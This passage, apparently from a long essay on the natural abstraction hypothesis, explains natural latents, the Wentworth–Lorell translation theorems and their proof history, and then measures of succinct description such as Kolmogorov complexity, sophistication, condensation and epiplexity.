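The telephone theorem requires a chain of states and applies in the limit of infinite distance. Wentworth's later work with David Lorell needs only two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two places or two times. A natural latent Λ over these parts satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent given the latent:

P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ).

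The second is redundancy, which means that each part on its own determines the latent:

H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Temperature nearly satisfies both conditions for two well-separated portions of the air in the jug. Someone could measure it in either portion, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of X₁ satisfies mediation, because someone who has the record can't learn anything more about X₁ from X₂. A constant satisfies redundancy, because it can be worked out without any information. A latent that satisfies both conditions must include everything that accounts for the relationship between the parts (mediation) and only what is present in both parts (redundancy).

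Many pairs of variables have no natural latent, because the requirements are strict. If Λ can be computed as both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. By mediation, Λ must also account for the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell describe a kind of system that comes close to meeting these requirements. Part of its state almost certainly stays the same over a long period, while the rest changes so much that it retains no information about its starting point. The part that stays the same is then an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states. It corresponds to the conserved quantity in the telephone theorem, but over a finite time.

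### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Two people can make exactly the same predictions using completely different internal models, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem gives conditions under which the concepts in one model are still available in the other. Its main assumptions are that two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could, in principle, work out the value of Alice's.

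The "if" half has a short proof. Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so one can compute it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses the complete record of X₁ as his latent, which the assumptions allow. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent has to satisfy redundancy to guarantee that it is a function of his in both cases.

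If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other. They contain the same information under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal predictions. Alice and Bob may disagree about the rest of the world, but they have to agree exactly about X₁ and X₂, and about where one part ends and the other begins. Real learners with different experience seldom do. Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal natural latents. Suppose Alice is certain that two hard drives are blank, while Bob allows one chance in a million that both contain the same random file of ten million bits. As long as the drives turn out to be blank, Alice's and Bob's predictions are almost impossible to tell apart. Alice's natural latent is a constant, since she expects no variation. Bob's is the content that the drives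 share, and its entropy is about 10 bits, because a one-in-a-million chance of ten million bits adds ten bits to the average.

The theorem also doesn't show that agents will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they will. First, any latent that satisfies mediation must contain at least as much information as the natural latent, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another should tend to use the natural one. Second, a natural latent contains everything that each part determines by itself, so a system that has to reason reliably when it can't rely on any single input should tend to track it.

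### Two batches of coin flips

A gas has no exact natural latent, since the molecules in one portion could by chance move as if the gas had a different temperature. Nearly everything else outside mathematics also lacks one, so a theory restricted to exact natural latents would have almost no applications. It therefore matters a great deal whether the theorem still holds when there are small errors.

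It does. Suppose that, given Bob's latent, the two parts still share ε_med bits of mutual information, and that each part alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's satisfies

H(Λ_Alice|Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" in this sense, for a conditional entropy close to zero.

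To see how small the errors can be, take a coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with each bias equally likely, and flip it in two batches of 100. Let Alice's latent be the bias, which takes 1 bit to specify. It satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. It doesn't satisfy redundancy exactly, because any sequence of flips is possible with either bias. But suppose someone guesses the bias from one batch, choosing 70% if more than half of the flips were heads, 30% if fewer than half were, and either at random if there was a tie. The guess will be wrong for about 1 batch in 64,000. On average, one batch leaves only 0.00006 bits of uncertainty about the bias. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, it must almost completely determine the bias, leaving at most about 0.00013 bits of uncertainty.

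With three flips in each batch, this breaks down:

| Flips in each batch | Chance that one batch gives the wrong bias | Chance that the two batches disagree | Uncertainty about the bias after one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 34% | 0.69 bits |
| 10 | 9.9% | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.0016% | 0.003% | 0.00006 bits |

With three flips, the bias still satisfies mediation exactly, but the bound is now 1.39 bits. The bias has only 1 bit of entropy, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Bob could use the first three flips as his latent, and someone who knew them could make only a poor guess at the bias.

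How we divide the observations is therefore crucial. A single flip gives little information about the coin's bias, so if each flip counted as a separate part, the bias would fall far short of the redundancy condition. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two halves, provided that 500 rolls are enough to estimate the die's bias reasonably precisely.

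Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the bias can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability and each batch has 1,000 flips. No finite batch determines the bias exactly, so they consider which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. According to the theorem, the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

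### Stochastic and deterministic latents

People would want to count the unknown bias of that last coin as a natural abstraction, even though neither batch determines it. An older, weaker definition, the stochastic natural latent, was meant to include such cases. It still requires mediation, but each part only has to provide all the information about the latent that both parts provide together, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0. Natural latents that each part determines are called deterministic.

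In the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem*, a commenter illustrates the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a coin that has its exact bias written on a label. Someone tosses the coin in two batches and counts the heads in each. Both batches give about equally good estimates of the label, so the commenter expects the whole label to be an approximate stochastic natural latent. The label's first binary digit, which records roughly whether heads is more or less likely than tails, is an approximate deterministic one. The approximation is less accurate for the whole label than for its first digit. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, a second batch as large as the first adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however large the batches are, but the uncertainty about the first digit keeps shrinking as the batches grow.

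A stochastic natural latent can also contain any amount of irrelevant noise. If someone wrote a random number on the back of the label, the label would satisfy the conditions just as well as before. This weakens the translation guarantee, because no other agent could be expected to know the number. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that an earlier version of their paper had a confusing caveat for this reason. But stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data. If the existence of a stochastic natural latent always implied the existence of a deterministic one with similar errors, researchers could search for stochastic latents and still rely on the theorem about deterministic ones.

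In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of this implication. On August 22 they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They showed that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, there is a deterministic one with errors of at most about 9ε. They first resampled the original latent, replacing it with a new one drawn at random from the distribution that X₂ alone implies. They then improved the new latent as far as possible and merged its values until X₂ determined which one applied.

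In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the first stage was wrong, because resampling doesn't preserve redundancy in the way the proof required. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, acknowledged the mistake and proved a substitute. The original argument measured errors by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which can be infinite. The substitute uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds 1 bit. Resampling approximately preserves both mediation and redundancy by this measure, but that was not enough to restore the full result.

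Gillen and Harwood then tried to repair the proof themselves. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports, among other results, that any latent that is a function of X₁ and X₂ together has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). These bounds are useful only when each part nearly determines the other in full detail, which is not the case for two batches of coin flips.

Lorell published a new proof on August 11, 2026. He had spent about a month working on it with AI models, and the result is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For any two variables with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that, for every other latent Λ,

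I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ].

The constant C is the same for all distributions, and in Lorell's proof it is 1,771, which makes the guarantee weak in practice. If a stochastic latent had a total error of a thousandth of a bit, the proof would guarantee only that a deterministic one has an error of at most 1.77 bits. For the coin with two possible biases, a constant latent that ignores all the flips does better, with an error of at most 1 bit. Other contributors soon reduced C to 698 and later to 96, which lowers the bound in the same example to less than a tenth of a bit. One of them also posted a proof that C can't be lower than about 1.95, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

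The implication now appears to be settled for two variables, and a contributor has extended it to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on the number. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. There is good reason to think this one does, because a reader who had independently written a formal version of the conjecture before the announcement was able to derive it from Lorell's proof. There is still no argument that a person can follow, and Lorell did not try to put the proof into prose.

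One natural strengthening is false. It would require the deterministic latent to have a mediation error no larger than the stochastic one's and a redundancy error at most some fixed number of times larger. A commenter obtained a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5, and it can be checked by hand. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, so they share 0.53 bits. Let the stochastic latent reveal X₁ 10% of the time and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.48 bits and its redundancy error is 0.047 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is slightly too large, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, ten times that of the stochastic one. If the stochastic latent revealed X₁ only 1% of the time, the ratio would be a hundred, and lower probabilities make it arbitrarily large.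 This doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, which adds the two errors together, so a smaller redundancy error can make up for a slightly larger mediation error.

The 2025 translation theorem does not depend on any of this, because it concerns deterministic latents. When the earlier proof failed, researchers lost only the assurance that they miss little by ignoring stochastic latents. The new proof restores that assurance to the extent that C is small.

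### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

In March 2023, before most of these results existed, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work on abstraction. They thought the subject important and had discussed their summary with him beforehand. They had also written the first complete proof of the telephone theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth published a sketch. Their main criticism was that the theorems supported the hypothesis much less than readers might suppose. Wentworth answered their criticisms in the comments.

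Wentworth had described it as more or less proven that our universe has low-dimensional summaries at large distances. The reviewers objected that there was no theorem about how many dimensions the summaries have. He conceded that he had been overexcited. Examples from physics had led him to assume that conserved quantities must be simple, which he now thought might not be true in general. Wentworth had also hoped to prove that, given the natural abstractions, the remaining details follow probability distributions of an especially convenient form. He told the reviewers that his proof was incorrect and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

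They also criticized the reliance on infinite distances. The speed of a rotating gear is useful to someone standing a few feet away, but it is irrelevant in another galaxy, where noise has drowned it out. Most of the concepts people care about are like this, so a theorem about what survives at infinite distance doesn't cover them. Wentworth agreed and said he was already working on finite versions. The 2025 theorem answers much of this objection, since its error bounds apply to any two parts of the world at any distance.

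The theory still depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. The position of either one is enough to tell which side both are on, so the side is redundant information. But one can describe the same system equally well by the midpoint between the particles and the distance and direction from one to the other, and physicists use both descriptions. In the second description, only the midpoint reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant.

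Wentworth replied that the physical world comes with a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally. Nobody would choose variables that each mix the states of five distant patches of space, and the theory doesn't depend on how one describes the inside of each patch. The critics were only partly persuaded, because the center of mass of many particles seemed to them a reasonable variable even though it combines information from many places. Wentworth's reply is convincing for something like the air in a jug, where neighboring molecules obviously belong together, but it is harder to apply to subjects such as law or psychology, where it is less clear what the patches would be.

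The reviewers were also worried by the lack of experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim and had announced a project to test it almost two years earlier, yet no major test had appeared. He answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He was still unsure about many details of the theory, which made it hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He defended his informal writing on similar grounds, saying it is better to wait for the right formal definitions than to add the wrong ones for the sake of rigor. This is a reasonable way to do early research, but it left outsiders with little to check. The invalid proof of 2025 suggests that the reviewers' concern about precision was reasonable, though others found the error within two months because the argument was explicit enough to test.

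The criticism that matters most for the proposal concerns how agents represent their abstractions. All the theorems are about mutual information and entropy, which ignore the difficulty of computation. The reviewers gave the example of a function whose output contains complete information about its input but which nobody can reverse in practice, like duck_master's hash. A reader had asked a similar question years earlier in a comment on *What is Abstraction?*, which was whether an encrypted summary would still be an abstraction. Wentworth replied that he had assumed unlimited computation, and that he expected a version of probability theory for reasoners with limited computation to exclude information that was too badly scrambled. In 2023 he fully agreed with the reviewers and said that representation had become his main project.

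The 2025 theorem has the same gap. Suppose Bob encrypts the coin's bias with random padding and uses the ciphertext as his latent. The two batches are independent given the ciphertext, so his latent satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent is a function of his, as the theorem requires. But without the key, Alice has no practical way to compute that function.

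## What it means for a description to be succinct

The proposal calls some knowledge succinct but doesn't define how to measure the length of a description. Entropy is not enough, because it is an average over all the values a variable might have taken. Flint's inspector has one machine with one pattern in its memory, and needs a measure that applies to that pattern.

### The shortest program

The standard measure for a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity. Write the object as a string of bits x and choose a programming language U. Then K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program p that prints x and stops:

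K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A million zeros have very low complexity, since a short program can print a zero a million times. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have very low complexity because a short program can calculate them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them.

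Conditional complexity, K(x|A), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given A as input. An oak's genome takes many bits to write out, but for someone who already has another oak's genome, a list of the differences is enough. To make the proposal more precise, let x be what an agent knows and A be a dictionary of natural abstractions. The agent's knowledge is succinct if K(x|A) is small.

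Neither definition depends on running time. If only one note of a certain length has a given hash, that note has low complexity given the hash, because a short program can find it by trying every note of that length, even though nobody could wait for the program to finish.

### Any fact is short in some language

K(x) depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

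|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C.

Putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that prints x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most about the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

Since C is the same for every x, it hardly matters for very long strings. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld finds this kind of result reassuring, noting in *Understanding as Compression* that the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data is rich enough. But the facts that people act on are often short. An interpreter of 10,000 bits is negligible next to an hour of video, but a report of which of two bridges is down contains only 1 bit. The theorem allows the description length of that report to differ between languages by thousands of times the size of the fact itself.

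For any given text, we can easily construct a language in which it has a short description. For example, we can put a 0 in front of every program in an existing language and let the program "1" print the complete works of Shakespeare. In the new language, those works have a complexity of 1 bit, and the shortest program for any other text is only one bit longer than before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because any interpreter for the new language has to contain those works.

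The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that a similar freedom affects what people can learn from evidence. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, say 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined from 2050 on will be blue.

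To answer the objection that the definition of "grue" includes a date, Goodman added the word "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2050, or green and not examined before then. Someone who grew up with these two words would need the date to define "green", as the color of things that are grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. So neither the evidence nor the length of the sentences favors "green" until somebody chooses the basic vocabulary.

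The proposal is meant to remove this freedom by allowing only natural abstractions into the dictionary, and it partly succeeds. Suppose two people both expect emeralds to stay green, but the second says that emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards. They make the same predictions, so if color is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that it can be recovered from the second person's concepts, which only rename it.

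But someone who expects newly examined emeralds to be blue from 2050 makes different predictions. The theorem doesn't apply to that person, and their expectations may have their own natural latents. To reject those expectations, we have to point out that an emerald's color comes from traces of metals such as chromium, and that nothing in the crystal depends on when somebody first looks at it. This is a good argument, but it relies on what we already know about emeralds.

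The dictionary also needs a price for each term. If it has 20,000 terms and they all cost the same, each takes about 14.3 bits, and a statement made of six terms takes about 86. Adding terms makes some statements shorter, so there has to be a rule for which ones to admit. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, require a new term to repay the cost of its definition over a whole family of tasks:

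L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f).

Here L(π) is the length of the new term's definition, L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a limited search can find without the term, and L′(f) is the length of the shortest it can find with the term. If a term has a 300-bit definition and saves 40 bits per task, its total savings exceed the length of its definition by the eighth task. The one-bit code for Shakespeare would fail this test unless people had to print the complete works repeatedly. The rule excludes most rigged vocabularies, but somebody still has to choose the family of tasks.

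### The rule and its exceptions

Most useful knowledge consists of regularities that have exceptions. A two-part code describes data in a way that keeps these separate, by stating a rule first and then adding whatever the rule leaves open. According to the minimum description length principle, the best rule H for the data x is the one that minimizes

L(H) − log₂ P(x|H).

The first term is the length of the rule. The second is the number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has the rule.

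Suppose a block of ten bits, five of them ones, repeats 100 times to make a string of 1,000 bits, and then noise flips 20 of these bits. Sending the resulting string as it is takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, the sender and receiver can agree on a format beforehand. The sender first gives the length of the repeating block (10 bits), the block itself (10 bits), and the number of exceptions (10 bits). Specifying which positions are the exceptions then takes 138 more bits, because there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 positions out of 1,000.

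| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit as it stands | none | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| A block of one bit, with about 500 exceptions | 21 bits | 995 bits | 1,016 bits |
| A block of ten bits, with 20 exceptions | 30 bits | 138 bits | 168 bits |
| A block of 1,000 bits, with no exceptions | 1,020 bits | 0 bits | 1,020 bits |

The one-bit block is too short to capture the pattern. The 1,000-bit block includes noise in the rule, so it would predict how the string continues no better than the ten-bit block, and it takes far more bits to describe. With the right rule, a person could discard the list of exceptions and still predict any bit in the string with 98% accuracy from 30 bits.

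In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this kind of comparison to say when a pattern exists. He printed several frames of black and white dots, showing the same vertical stripes with different amounts of noise. One can always describe a frame dot by dot, which he called the bit map. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For a frame of 900 dots, the bit map takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots have the wrong color, specifying the exceptions takes about 420 bits, which leaves 480 for the rule that generates the stripes. The rule needs far fewer, so the stripes are a real pattern. If noise has flipped each dot with a probability of one half, describing the frame by its stripes saves nothing.

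Critics might object that this makes patterns subjective, since one person could describe a frame with a simple rule and many exceptions while another used a complicated rule with few exceptions. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about which of them has found the true pattern. He replied that both patterns can still be real, because each lets its user predict the data better than chance, and what would be left to chance without them is a matter of fact. Which one to use depends on whether the extra accuracy justifies the effort of following a longer rule.

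### Random strings have the longest descriptions

The total length of a description doesn't measure how much structure there is to know, because noise adds length too. Fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 bits have a program of 980 bits or less, because there are too few short programs. Nearly all strings are therefore close to the maximum complexity, and these look like coin flips. The shortest description of the noisy striped string is about 170 bits, most of it noise. Likewise, a vacuum's memory could be enormously complex because of its camera's flickering pixels, whatever knowledge of people it contained.

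Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, measures only the structural part. In the simplest version, one looks for a set S of strings in which x is a typical member, meaning that nobody can describe x much more briefly than by giving its position in a list of the members. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest such set:

min { K(S) : K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c },

where c is a small allowance. For the string with the repeating block, S could be the set of all strings that differ from the perfect pattern in exactly 20 places, so the sophistication is about the length of the rule. For coin flips, S is the set of all strings of that length, which takes almost nothing to describe. Random strings and perfectly regular ones thus both have a low sophistication.

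Logical depth, which Charles Bennett also introduced in 1988, measures how long a string's shortest programs, or nearly shortest ones, take to run. Coin flips are shallow because their shortest program just copies them out. Bennett's example of a deep object was an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets on every day for a century. The table contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating it. By this measure, a record like Flint's carving of the moon is valuable because of the labor that went into it. That labor was slight for someone who watched the moon, but would be great for someone who had only the equations.

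Both measures are hard to apply to a real machine. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that any given system of mathematical proof has a limit L, and the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also rules out proving that a string has high sophistication, and that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes. Sophistication also assumes unlimited computation, so an encrypted message counts as simple if the original text was simple and the key is short.

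### Condensation

An agent usually needs to answer a specific question, which rarely requires everything it knows. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory of concepts, called condensation, that measures how much stored information an agent has to fetch to answer a question.

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors come with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, the equations should have their own notebook. Copying them into the notebooks for both subjects would make no difference to a visitor with one question, but the clerk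 would have to fetch them twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects.

In a small example from Kirchner (2026), *Elementary Condensation*, a coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three more flips each choose a word from that topic, either "cat" or "dog" for animals, and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The four flips make 4 bits in total. The table gives the number of bits a clerk must fetch under two of Kirchner's filing schemes and under a fully compressed code added here.

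| Filing scheme | To find one word | To find two words | To find all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One compressed code for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The topic in one notebook, each choice within it in another | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The compressed code is as short as possible overall, but the clerk has to fetch all of it to find a single word. Filing the words separately repeats the topic each time. In the third scheme, the length of what the clerk fetches for every request equals the entropy of the answer, the minimum possible. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. Misfiling the topic, for example by tagging it only for the second and third words, would make the clerk fetch more for some requests, because the first notebook would need its own copy.

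By this standard, knowledge is succinct if answering each question takes little more information than the answer contains, however much information is stored. A robot vacuum with a thousand hours of video could still have succinct knowledge of psychology if it also had a small model of people that it could consult without going through the video.

Condensation also has a theorem about agreement, which Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*. If two people condense the same data perfectly, each concept of one, together with all the broader concepts above it, determines the corresponding bundle of the other. The agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which all the shared information is in a single concept. The requirements are similarly strict, because each observation that a concept contributes to must determine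 that concept by itself, as each word determines the topic in Kirchner's example. Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no perfect condensation, because one flip doesn't reveal the bias.

The theorem has an approximate version, though it is not yet clear how many realistic cases it covers. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) discusses a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by one at each step. Someone could summarize the walk by recording its value at a few widely spaced times, and then at more times in between. Another person might choose different times. Their records won't correspond one to one, but a few of one person's records should be enough to estimate each of the other's. This is weaker than sharing a vocabulary, but it would still make translation possible.

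Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. One method, the sparse autoencoder, looks for features of which only a few are active at a time. It came 86% of the way to the ideal score in a test with seven planted concepts, each either present or absent. It did worse than principal component analysis, a much older method, when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier in the prompt, because it used up its features on individual words. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters most here, that two good condensations of the same data agree.

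The score itself also has problems. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. A good code needs only about 0.88 bits per bit of the string, but a notebook can't hold less than 1 bit, so filing the bits separately wastes space. The post suggests scoring each notebook by how probable its contents are, given a notebook that states the 70% figure. Demski's deeper worry is that the clerks' mental labor doesn't count toward the score. They can follow any instructions perfectly, however long it takes, so a notebook written in an unbreakable cipher would score as well as a plain one of the same length.

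### Epiplexity

The theory of Finzi and colleagues starts from the cost of computation. They consider data X from some source and allow only programs that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples like it, within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program P* that gives the shortest two-part code:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

The length of this program, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining term, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to a reader with this much time. Usable information measures how well a limited reader can predict something, while epiplexity measures how much the reader has to learn to make that prediction.

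Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. A k-bit seed gives an output with at most k bits of entropy, however long the output is. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner with realistic computing power, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant, so the output looks like noise to the learner and has almost no structure to learn.

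A learner with limited computation can also need structure that an unlimited learner wouldn't. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean would accept. A short program can list them by generating every possible string and checking each one, so they contain very little information in Kolmogorov's sense. But nobody has time to run that program to the end, so a mathematician does better with a long list of reusable lemmas and techniques.

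In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of 64 cells that turn on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules, so each takes 8 bits to specify. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating behavior, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively noise to them. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, and the epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and collide, and a model can predict better by learning the kinds of pattern and how they interact.

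The shortest description of what happens under rule 54 is the rule itself, but using it means simulating every step. In a further experiment, some models could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing power they did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain level they suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule. **The best description for a learner with limited time can therefore be much longer than the shortest one.**

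The differences are easier to see side by side. The lengths below leave out the fixed cost of a basic program.

| Data | Shortest program | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits with a repeating block and 2% errors | about 170 bits | low | about 140 bits |
| 1,000 coin flips | about 1,000 bits | low | about 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed | about 128 bits, plus the generator | low | about 1,000 bits |
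| The last row under rule 54, given the first | very short | high | medium |

Knowledge can be called succinct if a short program that the agent has time to run removes a large share of the uncertainty. The rule for the repeating block takes 30 bits and cuts the uncertainty from 1,000 bits to about 140. Low epiplexity alone is not enough, because coin flips have it too and no program reduces their uncertainty. A learner without the time to simulate rule 54 needs a longer program, so the same facts are less succinct for that learner than for a faster one.

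Unlike sophistication, epiplexity can be estimated from the training of a neural network. The rough method is to plot the model's prediction error during training and take the area between this curve and its final level. The heuristic argument for this is that a long, sustained improvement means the model has absorbed a lot of information. The estimates are typically several times larger than those from a more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long to run. When Finzi and colleagues compared equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the highest epiplexity. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail.

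They also trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the position before the moves. Both formats contain the same information, but the second is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position, and its epiplexity was higher. After further training, the models trained on the second format solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead. Here, the knowledge with the longer description transferred better. Finzi and colleagues caution that this needn't happen in general, because a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a later task.

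### Understanding as useful compression

Wilkenfeld makes the related argument that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He remembers a fellow student who had memorized an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one line, he would have been stuck. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and can reconstruct the rest. The logician therefore understands the proof better, even if the student could have recited more of its lines on the day of the exam.

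One objection to this account is that understanding something may just be having useful knowledge of it, in which case compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding has to extend to new cases, and that it would be odd to treat someone who can derive one new consequence from a theory as the equal of someone who can produce whole new proofs. He argues that once we count how much a person can generate from what she has stored, we have accepted that compression matters.

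This reply works well when there are many new cases to deal with. It is weaker for the driver at the bridges, who has one fact to remember and one decision to make. Wilkenfeld doesn't think compression is enough by itself either, since what a person generates has to be of a kind that is useful in the context. Someone who could list the fonts in every logic textbook would have information about logic books, but it wouldn't help her pass a logic exam.

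## Whether the right level depends on the agent's goals

The list of fonts would be very useful to a designer working on the next edition of the textbooks. What counts as a good summary of the books seems to depend on what the reader wants to do with them. This is a problem for the proposal, which relies on the world to fix the level of description. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. The proposal holds for every agent only if one vocabulary is right for all of them.
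2. A vocabulary is right for an agent only if it gives short descriptions of the distinctions that the agent's choices depend on.
3. Agents with different goals depend on different distinctions.
4. No vocabulary gives short descriptions of every distinction that some goal could depend on.
5. So either the proposal fails for some agents, or the vocabulary has to change with the goal.

If the vocabulary changes with the goal, "natural" means little more than "useful to this agent", and the proposal is close to a tautology.

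*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post on LessWrong, supports premise 3 with a game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white pixels. An agent moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. One agent scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central 4-by-4 square. Both agents see the whole board and must keep their programs short. The post predicts that the first will form concepts for the top and bottom halves, and the second will form concepts for the rim and the middle. This is only a thought experiment, but the prediction is hard to doubt.

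The same board supports premise 4. A goal of this kind assigns a color to each of the 36 pixels, so there are 2³⁶ goals, about 69 billion. Any vocabulary has only about 2 million descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so more than 99.99% of the goals need a longer one. The argument therefore works if the proposal has to cover every possible goal. A defender of the proposal has to show that the goals of real agents are much less varied, or that no agent could do anything about most of these distinctions.

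### Pressure and the position of one particle

The alignment researcher Martín Soto published a conversation with Wentworth as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024). Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about such patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

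Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural. Suppose the task is to predict the particle's position from earlier measurements of the gas. Pressure, temperature and volume capture almost all the information the earlier state contains about the later one, which includes the particle's position, so they are a sufficient summary for this task too. He allowed an exception for an agent that cares about a very fine detail, such as the tenth most significant bit of the particle's position. The agent then needs no summary, because no measurement would predict that detail better than a guess.

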